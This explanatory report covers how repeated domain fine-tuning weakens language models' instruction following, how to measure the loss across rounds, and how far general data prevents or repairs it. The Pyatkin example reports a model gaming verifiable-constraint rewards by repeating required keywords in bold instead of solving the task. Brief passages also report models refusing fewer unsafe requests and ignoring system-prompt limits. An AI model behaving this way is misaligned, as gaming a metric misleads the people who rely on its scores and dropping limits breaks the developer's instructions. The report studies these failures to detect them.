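# Loss of Instruction Following After Repeated Domain Training of Language Models, and How Far General Data Restores It

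## What repeated domain training is and what it can cost

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given some words, it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), picks a token, and repeats. Companies and research groups take models that already work as general assistants and train them further on one subject, such as law, medicine, mathematics or a firm's own documents. The model usually gets better at that subject, but it often gets worse at following instructions on other subjects. An organisation that repeats the training every few months risks further loss each time.

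### How training makes an assistant

A language model is first pretrained on an enormous amount of web pages, books and code. Training adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that it predicts each next token better. The model learns grammar, facts and some ability to reason this way, but it does not learn to follow instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) points out that predicting the next token of a web page is a different objective from doing what a user wants. For example, a purely pretrained model may well continue a question with more questions.

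Post-training is all training after that. Some writers use the word more narrowly. *On-Policy Distillation*, an article from the AI company Thinking Machines, puts the teaching of domain knowledge into a separate "mid-training" stage. A firm that runs this stage on a finished assistant faces the same problem, whatever the stage is called.

Post-training mostly uses four methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce example answers token by token. The loss at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token in the example answer, so training makes that token more likely after the same question and the preceding part of the answer. Ouyang and colleagues used SFT with about 13,000 prompts and answers, mostly written by hired labellers.

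In preference training, people rank several answers to the same prompt. In Ouyang's version, the rankings train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer a person would prefer, and the language model then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses no reward model. It trains on pairs of answers, raising the probability of the preferred one relative to the rejected one, with a frozen copy of the starting model as the reference point.

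The last step of Ouyang's recipe uses reinforcement learning, a general method in which the model writes an answer, something scores it, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The scorer can be a reward model or, for mathematics and code, a program that checks the result. One score for a whole answer provides little information. In an example from Thinking Machines, a model learns that "21" was wrong but not which step caused the error.

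Distillation trains a student model to match a teacher model's next-token probabilities. The teacher can generate the text for the student to imitate, much as in SFT. In on-policy distillation, the student generates the text and the teacher scores each token. The penalty for each token is the student's log-probability minus the teacher's. Averaged over the student's own text, this penalty is a KL divergence, which measures how far one model's probabilities differ from another's and is zero when they agree. "On-policy" means only that the current version of the model being trained generates the training text.

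Developers commonly apply several of these in sequence. In *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open models, precise instruction following improved from stage to stage, most of all in the final stage of reinforcement learning. A company that downloads such a model and trains it on its own documents is therefore adding training after the stage that most improved instruction following.

### An assistant retrained every quarter

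Suppose a maker of industrial pumps downloads an instruction-tuned model. In January its engineers turn manuals and service reports into several thousand questions with short answers, fine-tune the model on them, test it and deploy it. In April, when there are new manuals, they repeat the process, starting from the January model rather than the original download. They do the same in July and October, each time starting from the most recent model.

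The pumps are the target domain, the subject or task that the repeated training should improve. The model the engineers downloaded is the original model. A round is one complete cycle of preparing data, training and evaluating that starts from the model the previous cycle produced, so the firm has run four rounds by the end of the year. If the engineers had returned to the original model each quarter and trained it on all the documents at once, they would have repeated the first round with more data, and damage could not have carried over from one quarter to the next.

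Real projects resemble parts of this procedure. *Industrial-Instruction* (2026) describes fine-tuning a model on Panasonic industrial documents. Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B, an open model, on the company's internal documents, and wanted it to learn their contents while still following instructions as well as before. Both are single runs. *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes repeated rounds of training for self-driving. Each round starts from the model saved in the previous round and trains on newly generated traffic scenarios, a limited sample of earlier ones, and a set proportion of real driving logs. This example illustrates the procedure clearly, but its results are not evidence about a model that answers letters, because the task is so different.

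Out-of-distribution instruction following means following instructions of a kind, or on a subject, that the training data did not contain. The pump data contain questions about seals and flow rates, with answers of a sentence or two. A request for a poem in Spanish is outside the data because of its subject. A request for a flow rate in exactly three bullet points is also outside the data, even though it is about pumps, because no training example included a formatting requirement like that.

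### A letter in lowercase

*InstructReplay* (Shi, Kou and Zhou, 2026) gives a small example of how domain training can weaken instruction following. It comes from IFEval, a test of 541 prompts whose instructions a program can check. One prompt asks for a letter, all in lowercase, urging a friend to vote. Before fine-tuning, SmolLM3-3B, a small open model, wrote 155 words without a capital letter. After the researchers fine-tuned it on questions and answers about recent biomedical articles, it replied, "Please go and vote in the upcoming election." The capital P breaks the lowercase rule, and the reply is hardly a letter because it is only one sentence long.

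The biomedical questions had nothing to do with letters or voting, but the domain answers used in training were short. They averaged about 30 tokens, compared with about 340 for the original models' answers to general instructions. Fine-tuning taught the models new facts, but it also taught them to answer briefly, even when a short answer did not suit the request. Across three small models and two domains, Shi and colleagues found that the models whose answers shrank most tended to lose most on IFEval. Brevity probably doesn't explain the whole loss, since answers failed more often when they were either much shorter or much longer than the original model's. Every run started from the original model, so these results describe only a first round of domain training.

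A model can also apply its new habit to inputs that don't call for it. In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Tang, Hua and colleagues (2026) trained models to estimate nutrients from English descriptions of meals. One trained model answered "Hello, world!" with a quantity of carbohydrate. When the models were given a meal description in another language and told to reply in that language, the original models mostly did, but the trained ones almost never did.

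### Forgetting, and the alignment tax

Neural-network researchers have long called losses of this kind catastrophic forgetting, and *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) cites work on it from as far back as 1989. In the classical experiment, a network learns task A, then task B, and the experimenter tests it on A again. Each task has its own dataset and accuracy figure, and the experimenter still has the data for A and can mix some back in. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2023) notes that such studies usually assume datasets of similar size, so repeating a tenth of the old data adds little training and works well.

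This picture fits an assistant badly because nobody can list its old tasks, and the firm that downloaded it often lacks the data that made it an assistant. The model may also lose a habit rather than a piece of knowledge. Thede and colleagues therefore split a model's behaviour into what it can do under ideal prompting, what it does by default, and how reliably it carries out instructions. They trained seven models on legal and medical material and found the largest changes in default behaviour and in robustness, for example to a change of language. One legal model kept its scores on general knowledge and IFEval but got much worse in other languages.

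They reserve the word "forgetting" for changes that do harm. Here it means a fall in any ability or behaviour of the original model after further training, even if some prompt can still bring the ability out. This definition is more practical for someone who has to judge a round of training, because they can count every loss first and decide afterwards which ones do harm. For example, the pump engineers may be happy with short answers about pumps, but they would still want to know that the model's answers had become short on every subject.

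"Alignment tax" originally referred to the opposite worry, that an AI which robustly tries to do what its user wants might be less competent than one built without that concern. The tax is the difference in competence. The earliest use recorded in Wiktionary's *alignment tax* entry is a 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the AI researcher and writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, a co-author of Ouyang's paper, later broadened the term to cover any extra burden of aligning a system, including staff time and delay. He calls lost ability the performance tax.

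Researchers soon measured that performance tax. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, gave their models a long prompt of fictional helpful conversations. With the prompt, small models did worse at tasks such as coding, while large models lost little or no performance. Prompting left the models' parameters unchanged. Ouyang and colleagues' preference training did change them, and it lowered scores in reading comprehension and in translation from French. Lin and colleagues found that a smaller model's translation and reading comprehension kept falling as its preference reward rose, and they treated the tax as a case of catastrophic forgetting.

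In all this work, the model becomes more helpful but loses some ability. Domain training does the opposite. The pump firm's model gains ability in the firm's subject but gets worse at following instructions. People now use "alignment tax" loosely for both effects, so it is worth checking which one is meant.

### Preventing the loss and repairing it

The question of whether general data (chat, writing, coding and other examples from outside the target domain) "restores" instruction following covers both prevention and repair. The pump firm could try to prevent the loss by adding general examples to the January training mix, a technique usually called replay. Or it could train on pump documents alone, discover the damage in February, and try to repair the model by training it on general examples. A test of prevention compares two models trained from the same starting point, one with general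 data in its mix and one without. A test of repair measures how much instruction following a single damaged model regains after training on general data.

Preventing the loss of instruction following and restoring it after it is lost need separate tests. Shi and colleagues also trained a version of SmolLM3-3B on biomedical questions alongside its own earlier answers to general instructions, and this version wrote a proper 195-word letter in lowercase. But its training included general data throughout, so the result doesn't show whether a model that has already become terse would recover if trained on the same material.

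Preventing the loss requires control of the domain training, which someone who downloads a finished specialist model does not have. *HyperRepair* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides existing remedies into those that intervene during fine-tuning and those that work on a model afterwards. Mixing general data into the domain training may slow the learning of the domain, while general training afterwards may undo some of what the model has just learned.

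Early evidence on prevention was mixed. Ouyang and colleagues added updates on pretraining text to their reinforcement learning and greatly reduced the loss of earlier abilities, without making labellers like the answers less. Lin and colleagues also replayed pretraining text, in amounts up to four times their preference data, but averaging the weights of the models before and after training worked better on two of three benchmarks. They suspected that their replay sample was too small, at about 0.01% of the pretraining data. Both experiments tried to preserve abilities during preference training, which is a different problem from preserving instruction following during domain training. General data can also do harm. When Thede and colleagues replaced their legal training mix with a purely general one, some behaviours held up better and others worse.

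Thinking Machines tested both questions on one model, Qwen3-8B. When at least 30% of the training mix was chat data, the model kept most of its instruction following while it learned the company's documents, but no proportion of chat data preserved all of it. The company then ran on-policy distillation on general prompts, with the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher, and the model recovered about two thirds of its remaining loss on IFEval. This recovery doesn't support ordinary fine-tuning on chat examples, because a larger model got worse at following instructions when the company fine-tuned it on answers it had written itself.

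Over several rounds the two questions are linked, because a repair after the January round determines which model the April round starts from. Thinking Machines suggest alternating between learning new documents and distilling the old behaviour back in, though their experiment covers just one such cycle.

### Limits are instructions too

A stray capital letter does no harm, but a company that deploys an assistant also gives it standing instructions, normally in a system prompt that precedes every conversation. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, ranks instructions in a chain of command, with the platform's first, then the developer's, then the user's. The pump firm is the developer here. It might tell the assistant to discuss only pumps, never to promise a delivery date, and to report faults in a format that another program can read. A user might add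 that a summary must leave out a customer's name. Like the lowercase rule, each of these instructions limits how the assistant does a task.

They need not all fail together. In the legal training that Thede and colleagues studied, models still mostly followed rules about letter case and punctuation, even where their instruction following as a whole fell sharply. Some models also became less likely to refuse unsafe requests after preference training. So a model that still passes the lowercase test could have become worse at observing a much more important limit.

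The firm's pump quiz will not reveal any of this. In one case from Tang, Hua and colleagues, a model fine-tuned on mathematics correctly answered a problem about polynomial remainders but wrote the answer with a capital R, despite an explicit instruction to use only lowercase. A marker who looked only at the mathematics would give it full marks. Similarly, a test made up only of permitted questions can miss a model's failure to keep to limits on subject matter. In *Steer Model beyond Assistant* (2026), an experiment on prompting rather than domain training, models accepted 85 to 99% of the questions their system prompt allowed but refused only 18 to 58% of those it ruled out.

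A general-knowledge test can miss changes in how a model writes its answers. The Panasonic project checked for forgetting with MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, which is a reasonable test of whether a model has lost facts. Shi and colleagues ran a subset of MMLU on their fine-tuned models and scored it by the probability each model gave to the answer options, so the models did not have to write anything. The average score changed by less than half a point, even though the models' written answers to IFEval prompts shrank from a typical length of 190 words to 20.

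## Measuring instruction following before and after each round

The pump firm can find out how much instruction following the model lost in a round only if it tested the original model beforehand. Before the January training, its engineers should give the downloaded model every test they plan to use, then save the scores, the answers and each answer's pass or fail mark as a fixed record. After each later round, they compare the new model with the previous one and with the original, because a loss of two points per round looks harmless each time but adds up to eight points by the end of the year.

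The right tests depend on what the firm needs from its assistant. A quiz on pumps shows whether the training worked, and a public test such as IFEval measures general instruction following. The firm will probably have to write its own test for its standing instructions, such as the rule against promising a delivery date.

The engineers also have to keep the system prompt, the wording of each test prompt, the maximum answer length and the decoding settings the same every time they run the tests. Decoding settings determine how the model picks each token from its probabilities, and the main one is temperature. At temperature zero the model always picks the most probable token, and at higher values it picks less probable tokens more often. Thede and colleagues tested every model at temperature zero. The *Olmo 3* team used 0.6 and found IFEval one of its noisier tests, with a standard deviation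 of about 0.9 points between repeated runs of one model. Two runs of an unchanged model would therefore often differ by a point. Temperature zero is better for detecting small changes, but a firm that deploys its assistant at a higher temperature should sometimes test it there too.

These methods come from work on single training runs and finished models, not from studies of repeated rounds. They carry over easily because each round produces one new model to compare with the stored record.

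### How IFEval scores an answer

Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, built IFEval from instructions that a short program can check, because human marking is slow and expensive and a language model acting as judge can be wrong. They chose 25 types of instruction, including word limits, numbers of bullet points, forbidden words and a ban on commas. Each prompt combines a task with one or more of these instructions. They used a language model to remove illogical combinations and vary the phrasing, then checked and edited the prompts by hand.

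Suppose a prompt requires an email of under 100 words ending with "P.S. I do like the cake". The model writes 80 words and puts the postscript in bold, so the raw text has two asterisks on either side of the sentence. Under the strict rule, the program checks for the exact ending and doesn't find it, so the model gets credit for the word limit but not for the postscript.

The loose rule allows for this kind of slip. The program makes eight versions of the answer: the original, and versions without the asterisks, the first line, the last line or any combination of these. An instruction passes if at least one version satisfies it. Without the asterisks, the postscript is correct and the email passes on both counts. But the loose rule can also wrongly pass an email slightly over the word limit, if dropping the opening line brings it under. Zhou and colleagues therefore treat the loose rule as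 a complement to the strict one.

Answers can be scored in two ways under each rule. The prompt-level score is the share of prompts on which the model followed every instruction, and the instruction-level score is the share of individual instructions it followed. Under the strict rule, the email counts as a failed prompt but as one success out of two instructions. GPT-4's scores in 2023 ranged from 76.9% (prompt-level, strict) to 85.4% (instruction-level, loose) on the same set of answers.

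Researchers don't all report the same score. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026), for example, gives the average of all four. Anyone comparing rounds should pick one as the main score and keep the others. Prompt-level strict is a good choice because a user who gives two instructions usually wants both followed. The loose score helps explain a drop in the strict one. If strict accuracy falls after a round and loose accuracy doesn't, the model has probably picked up a habit such as opening with "Sure, here it is", and can still do what the prompt required.

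A more serious problem with IFEval is that its score doesn't depend on whether the model did the main task, as *LIFT* (2026), a paper on a newer benchmark, points out. If the capital P in the fine-tuned SmolLM3 model's one-sentence reply about voting had been lowercase, the reply would have passed the lowercase test even though it barely resembled a letter.

Training can make this much worse. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, used reinforcement learning to reward a model for satisfying checkable constraints. Its IFEval score rose from 81.1 to 92.2, but its score on AlpacaEval 2, a test in which a judge model rates general chat answers, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. In one example of overtraining, the prompt posed a pricing problem about a flower shop and required certain keywords and some highlighted text. The model just repeated the keywords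 in bold. A repair that used such rewards could raise the IFEval score above the original model's while making the answers worse. Reading a few dozen answers after each round, or having a judge model rate how well they do the task, can help catch this.

### IFBench and the held-out condition

A test is held out if developers have neither trained the model for it nor used it to make development choices. IFEval has become a poor held-out test for many models. By 2025, models with as few as two billion parameters scored above 80% on it, and some developers were generating training examples from its list of 25 instruction types. Pyatkin and colleagues suspected that models had learned those types rather than a general ability to follow precise instructions.

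Ai2 built IFBench to check. It has 300 prompts and 58 new types of constraint, such as keeping a two-to-one ratio of statements to questions. The tasks come from real, previously unreleased user conversations. Strict and loose scoring work much as in IFEval. Leading models of the time, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 50%. IFBench still separated models a year later, in May 2026, when Ai2 (2026) reported a top score of 82.9%.

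IFBench's difficulty is a drawback when testing small models. One version of OLMo 2 scored only 16.7% before special training. A model that starts this low has few points to lose, so its IFBench score could drop only slightly even after a damaging round. For small models, it is therefore better to run both tests.

IFBench also comes in two versions, so the engineers have to record which one they ran. In the single-turn version, the prompt contains both the task and the constraint. In the multi-turn version, the model gets an existing answer and has to revise it to fit a constraint. One of Pyatkin's trained models scored 45.9% on the single-turn version and 71.7% on the multi-turn version.

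*Olmo 3* uses the two tests together, labelling IFEval a development test and IFBench an unseen one. The model's reinforcement learning used prompts with up to five constraints, drawn from IFEval's own types and from a separate list of 29 training types written by Pyatkin and colleagues. IFEval therefore measures how well the model follows types of constraint it practised, and IFBench measures how far the skill extends to new ones. The finished 32-billion-parameter reasoning model led Qwen 3 32B by about 7 points on IFEval (93.8 against 86.5) and by about 31 on IFBench (68.1 against 37.3). IFBench was still not entirely unfamiliar to the model, because Pyatkin and colleagues had designed the 29 training types to teach skills that models lacked, such as counting and copying.

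Removing test prompts from the training data is not enough to keep a test held out. *Olmo 3* deleted training examples that shared enough eight-word sequences with a test prompt, but a new prompt with the same type of constraint passes that filter. Pyatkin and colleagues measured the effect of training on the same types by adding between 5 and 25 of IFEval's constraint types to their 29 training types. IFEval scores were highest with all 25 included, while IFBench scores depended much less on the number added. Models trained with sentence limits of 20 to 40 also did worse on IFEval's limits of 1 to 20 than models trained on the test's range.

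Suppose the pump firm mixes general data into its January training, and some of those examples require exactly three bullet points or forbid commas. A good IFEval score afterwards would show that the model follows the types of instructions it was just trained on, but would be weak evidence that it follows types it wasn't trained on. The engineers should search their general data for the constraint types in each test before deciding which test to count as held out.

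A test can also stop being held out when developers use it to make choices. If the firm tries ten proportions of general data and keeps the one with the best IFBench score, that score will tend to overstate how well the chosen model follows instructions, because part of its lead is luck. *Tulu 3* (2024), an earlier project on post-training open models, kept a separate set of unseen tests and did not look at the scores during development. A firm can do the same by setting one test aside and running it only on the model it has already chosen.

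### Testing more than instruction following

In March 2026, Thede and colleagues published CapTrack, an attempt to measure the rest of an assistant's behaviour just as systematically. It adapts 28 existing benchmarks and sorts them into three groups by the behaviour they test. CAN (what a model can do) tests knowledge, reasoning and working in other languages. WILL (what it does by default) tests whether it answers or refuses, how much it includes, and the length and format of its answers. HOW (how it carries out instructions) includes IFEval and tests of tool use, long conversations, long documents and citations.

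Some of the adaptations separate problems that an ordinary score would combine. For example, CapTrack requires answers to school mathematics problems in a fixed machine-readable format, then measures how often a program can read them. The pump firm could test its fault reports in the same way, since a model may diagnose a fault correctly and still produce a report that the firm's software rejects.

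CapTrack expresses each result as a percentage change from the original model's score. A fall from 80 to 76 is a 5% loss, and a fall from 40 to 36 is a 10% loss, although both are four points. This makes very different measures comparable, and Thede and colleagues sort the losses into bands:

| Loss relative to the original model | Band |
|---|---|
| Less than 1% | None |
| 1% to 5% | Minor |
| 5% to 10% | Moderate |
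| 10% to 20% | Major |
| More than 20% | Catastrophic |

The legal model that got worse in other languages, a Qwen 3 model with 80 billion parameters, shows why relying on a single score is risky. Its IFEval score rose by 0.7% and its score on MMLU-Pro, a hard general-knowledge test, rose by 0.4%, so someone who ran only those two tests would have approved it. But its multilingual robustness fell by 16.4%, a major loss, and the length measure fell by 4.3%. Averaging the four changes would also have hidden the major loss, because the mean is a loss of 4.9%, which falls in the minor band. A pump maker with customers in Germany and Brazil would care far more about the multilingual result than about the average.

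Interpreting the bands takes some judgement. The firm may want shorter answers, in which case a "minor" loss of length isn't a problem. Also, 14 of CapTrack's 52 measures rely on a judge model. Thede and colleagues compared ten judges and found that the percentage changes typically varied by only about 1.1 points between them, so the choice of judge could explain a 1% fall but probably not a 16% one. A firm should also use the same version of the same judge in every round.

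### How much of a change is chance

A test is a sample of prompts, and a different sample of the same kind would give a different score, even at temperature zero. The standard error measures the typical size of that variation. If a model passes a share p of n prompts, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). When p is near 50%, it is about 7 percentage points on 50 prompts, 2.9 on IFBench's 300 and 2.1 on IFEval's 541. The true pass rate usually lies within two standard errors of the measured one, or about 14 points on a 50-prompt test and about 4 on the full IFEval.

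An AI agent wasted a lot of work by ignoring this. *Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, August 2026), a study of agents that carry out machine-learning research on their own, set 36 long tasks. In one of them, the agent had to choose up to 5,000 training examples from a pool of 50,000 to maximize a small Qwen model's IFEval score after fine-tuning. The agent could change only the selection of data, not the training method.

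One agent, running on the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, tested its early attempts on only 50 IFEval prompts. Its second attempt scored 52%, compared with 48% for the model without fine-tuning. That is a difference of two prompts, well under one standard error. The agent treated it as real progress and made about eight separate attempts to reproduce or beat the 52% score, each with more than 20 minutes of training. The test script also sometimes returned old saved results, which added to the confusion.

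When the agent finally ran all 541 prompts, it found that fine-tuning had been lowering the score, which was 47.3% for the untouched model. Its best result only matched that score, using eight training examples and a single parameter update. This account comes from the agent's own notes, which are not quite consistent. The agent put the wasted effort at about eight rounds in one passage and six in another. Even if the notes are unreliable, the sample size means that a 50-prompt test can't detect a four-point change, though it can catch a model that has stopped working.

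### Comparing answers to the same prompts

The engineers can learn much more from the same 541 prompts by comparing the two models prompt by prompt, so they should store every pass and fail mark, not only the total. Most prompts are easy or hard for both models, and the difference between the models comes only from the prompts on which the result changed.

In an invented example, the original model passes 433 prompts (80.0%) and the January model passes 411 (76.0%), a fall of about four points. If the engineers treat the two scores as independent, the standard error of the difference is 2.5 points. The plausible range for the change then runs from a fall of nine points to a gain of almost one, so they can't rule out that there was no change.

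Comparing the two models' answers prompt by prompt gives a more precise estimate of the loss. The original model passed and the January model failed on 38 prompts, and the reverse happened on 16. The standard error of a paired difference is √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n, where b and c are the two counts of changed prompts and n is the total number of prompts. Here it is about 1.3 points, which narrows the estimated fall to between 1.4 and 6.7 points. The loss is very probably real. McNemar's test supports this by treating each of the 54 changed prompts as a coin toss. A fair coin would produce a split at least as uneven as 38 to 16 less than once in a hundred tries.

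The calculation should use whole prompts as its units. Instructions within one prompt tend to succeed or fail together, so treating them as independent makes a result look more certain than it is. The engineers should also read the 38 new failures, because they may find a pattern they couldn't see from a total, such as most of the answers being too short.

CapTrack's bands measure the size of a change but not how likely it is to be due to chance. For a model that starts at 80% on IFEval, the "minor" band begins at a loss of 0.8 points, or about four prompts, which could easily be noise. With 52 measures and the usual 5% threshold, two or three would show a "significant" change by luck even if the model hadn't changed. It helps to decide before the round which few scores will count, and to retest any surprising result on fresh prompts.

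None of this accounts for randomness in training either. A second January run with the same data in a different order would produce a slightly different model. The engineers can ignore this variation when deciding whether to deploy this particular model, but to decide whether one training recipe is better than another, they would need several runs of each.

### The recovered fraction

Once a loss is established, the next thing to measure is how much of it a remedy undoes. The recovered fraction is the share of the lost score that the remedy saves or regains:

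recovered fraction = (remedied score − damaged score) / (original score − damaged score)

Suppose the original model scores 80 on IFEval, training on pump documents alone lowers its score to 68, and a repair raises it to 76. The model lost 12 points and regained 8, so the recovered fraction is 8/12, or 67%. The same formula works for prevention, with the damaged score taken from the model trained without general data and the remedied score from the model trained with it.

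The Thinking Machines figure of about two thirds is this kind of recovered fraction, but it covers only the loss that chat data did not prevent.

The same remedy can have very different recovered fractions on different tests. If the pump model had fallen from 40 to 30 on IFBench and the repair had raised it only to 33, its recovered fraction there would be 30%. The difference from its IFEval result would probably arise because the repair data included IFEval's types of instruction, so the held-out figure is more reliable.

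Li and colleagues use the same ratio to measure how well research agents recover from a setback, but they limit it to values between 0 and 1. Removing that limit is better for judging a remedy, because a negative value means the remedy made things worse and a value above 1 means the model now scores higher than the original on that test. A value above 1 is also a reason to check whether the model was trained on material similar to the test.

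The fraction becomes unreliable when the loss is small. A one-point error in the repaired score shifts the fraction by about 8 percentage points when the loss is 12 points, but by 50 when the loss is two points. It is therefore best to report the three scores along with the fraction, and the domain score as well, since a remedy can recover the whole loss by undoing the domain training.

Over several rounds, the formula has to keep using the original model's score as its baseline. Suppose the original model scored 80, and the repaired January model starts the April round at 76, falls to 70 and recovers to 74. The April repair regained 4 of the 6 points lost from 76, again 67%, but only 4 of the 10 points lost from the original 80, or 40%. A firm that resets its baseline every quarter could report the same 67% each time while its assistant kept getting worse.

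## What happens over successive rounds

The pump firm's scores in these examples are invented, and few real ones are available to replace them. No study found for this report measures held-out instruction following after each of many rounds of domain training, both with and without general data. The closest experiments mostly test mathematics, general knowledge or answering questions about images.

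This gap matters because the drop after one round is a poor guide to later drops. Suppose the January training lowers the firm's IFEval score from 80 to 72. That result is consistent with a drop of 8 points every round, which would leave the score at 48 after the October round, and also with drops that halve each round, which would leave it at 65.

### Three kinds of repetition

In research, "iterative" or "continual" training can mean three things. It can mean more steps within one run, where each step adjusts the parameters slightly on one batch of examples. It can mean repeated rounds on one domain, as when the pump firm trains on new manuals every quarter. It can also mean training on a sequence of different domains, such as pump manuals in January, employment contracts in April and tax rules in July.

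Results from one kind of repeated training may not apply to another. The learning rate, which sets the size of each step, usually shrinks towards zero over a run, and a new round normally raises it again. Studies of domain sequences mostly test whether the model can still handle tasks from earlier domains. The pump firm also wants to know whether its model can still write letters and poems and follow formatting rules, which its training never covered.

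### More steps within one run

In October 2025, Thinking Machines published IFEval curves for Qwen3-8B during fine-tuning on the company's documents. The score fell whatever proportion of chat data the company mixed in. The learning rate decreased linearly during the run, and as it got smaller, the score stopped falling and then slowly rose. The score never returned to the original 85%, and a model trained on documents alone finished at 45%.

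A copy saved halfway through such a run could therefore follow instructions worse than the finished model, despite having less training. The company doesn't explain the partial recovery. Large steps may add noise that smaller steps average out, but the curves aren't enough to confirm that.

Scores can also rise and fall several times. *Lost in the Flow with Code Talkers* (2026) describes tests of model copies saved during one run of instruction tuning on code. The run started from a pretrained coding model with 7 billion parameters, not from a finished assistant. A small amount of instruction data brought out instruction following, but further training did not consistently preserve the gain. Some of the movement may be test noise, but two saved copies are still too few to establish a trend.

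### Repeated rounds on one domain

Wu, Li and Liu ran an early experiment with true rounds in *Progress or Regress?* (July 2024). They first fine-tuned pretrained models on a set of problems with known answers, such as GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. In each later round, the latest model wrote 50 answers to every training problem. The researchers checked the final answers against the known ones, then trained that model on its own output.

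Iterative SFT trained the model on only its correct answers, iterative DPO trained it on pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer, and a third method alternated between the two. All three improved the GSM8K score. Mistral-7B scored 61.8% after the initial fine-tuning, and its best later score was 68.9% with SFT, 71.0% with DPO and 72.8% with alternation. Across models and tasks, the gains tended to level off or reverse slightly after four or five rounds.

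Wu and colleagues then tested the Mistral models trained on GSM8K on harder problems, the algebra questions in the MATH dataset. More rounds of iterative SFT significantly lowered accuracy, and so did alternation. Iterative DPO raised accuracy but also widened the gap between easy and hard problems. They measured this gap as the difference in accuracy between the easiest and hardest of five difficulty levels, divided by accuracy on the easiest.

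They concluded that DPO had improved accuracy on easy problems at the expense of hard ones, but a wider relative gap alone doesn't prove that. If accuracy on the easiest level rose from 40% to 60% while accuracy on the hardest stayed at 10%, the gap would still widen from 0.75 to 0.83.

The experiment shows that a score on the trained task can rise over several rounds while a closely related ability gets worse. However, it tested mathematics rather than instruction following, and it used pretrained models, which had no assistant behaviour to lose.

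Sick, Hoyer and colleagues (2026) ran a more recent and much longer experiment in *On-Policy Self-Training*. They had a small Gemma 4 model write questions and answers on named topics, then filtered them. They then used on-policy distillation between two copies of the model, showing only the teacher the generated answer and its reasoning. Each new round continued from the previous copies and used questions that didn't duplicate earlier ones.

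The MMLU score changed as follows:

| Rounds completed | MMLU score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 37.5 |
| 3 | 43.1 |
| 7 | 47.7 |
| 12 | 46.2 |
| 20 | 46.2 |

The small fall after round seven could be chance, since scores from repeated training runs had a standard deviation of 0.8 points. It is encouraging that the model did not collapse over 20 rounds, but these scores cover only the target domain, since the topics came from MMLU's own subjects. Sick and colleagues did not run IFEval, and they tested other abilities only on finished models, with mixed results. After training on three domains together, the model gained 6.2 points on a science test but lost 4.9 on MATH-500, a set of harder mathematics problems.

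*IFDECORATOR* (2025) reports IFEval scores after each of eight rounds of DPO on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The original model scored 72.6%. Later scores ranged from 71.5% to 72.6%, and the last equalled the original. This 1.1-point range corresponds to six of the test's 541 prompts and is well within its standard error of about two points.

Eight rounds of training therefore need not weaken instruction following. However, this training targeted instruction following, so it is a poor guide to the effect of eight rounds on pump manuals. The same limitation applies to *ImproveAnyTask* (2026), a system that runs training rounds without people, because several of its rounds targeted IFEval.

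Work on self-adapting models is closer to the pump firm's situation, since the firm needs to add new documents. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025), a model reads a passage, writes out what follows from it, and fine-tunes on what it wrote. After many such edits in a row, the model got worse at answering questions about the earlier passages. *STABLE* (2025) adds a check to each edit to limit this forgetting. The finding suggests that the July manuals could displace some of what the model learned in January, but it concerns facts, not whether the model will still write a letter in lowercase when asked.

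### A sequence of different domains

*Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training* (Lai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports the most informative experiment on successive rounds of training. It trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a model that accepts images and text, on seven sets of visual questions in turn, on subjects ranging from school science to medical images. It compared SFT with several kinds of reinforcement learning, including GRPO, which samples a group of answers to each question and makes those that score above the group's average more likely.

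By the end of the sequence, the score on the science questions had fallen from 95.2% to 76.1% with SFT, and from a peak of 95.6% to 93.0% with GRPO. Across the seven tasks, final scores were on average 10.4 points below each task's best score with SFT and 2.3 points below with GRPO.

Lai and colleagues also tested abilities that the sequence did not train, though only at the end and not after each task. MMMU is a test of university-level questions with images, MMLU-Pro is the general-knowledge test used in CapTrack, and POPE checks whether a model reports objects that aren't in a picture. These are the scores when the model reasoned before answering:

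| Test | Original model | SFT in sequence | SFT on all seven at once | GRPO in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | 52.1 | 40.1 | 47.8 | 54.2 |
| MMLU-Pro | 47.5 | 30.6 | 33.2 | 48.3 |
| POPE | 86.6 | 81.4 | 84.9 | 88.5 |

The column for training on all seven at once shows how much of the damage comes from training in stages. On MMLU-Pro, SFT in sequence lowered the score by 16.9 points and SFT on everything together lowered it by 14.3, so most of the loss would have happened without the stages. On MMMU, the losses were 12.0 and 4.3 points, so training in stages made the loss much larger. A firm that retrains the original model each quarter on all its documents would avoid only the part of the loss that comes from training in stages.

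SFT used a learning rate ten times higher than GRPO's, so GRPO's advantage may come from the method, the smaller steps, or both.

The researchers also tried replay with a 25% share of earlier data, using a smaller model and a shorter sequence of three tasks. Replay reduced SFT's average forgetting from 4.4 to 2.8 points, but it also slightly lowered average final accuracy, from 70.5% to 69.9%. GRPO without replay lost 0.4 points. This test used replay to protect earlier tasks in the sequence, which differs from using general data to protect an assistant's behaviour.

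In one text-only test, Lai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K and medical exam questions in both orders. Average forgetting was 8.7 to 10.4 points with SFT and under 2 with GRPO, so the pattern isn't limited to images.

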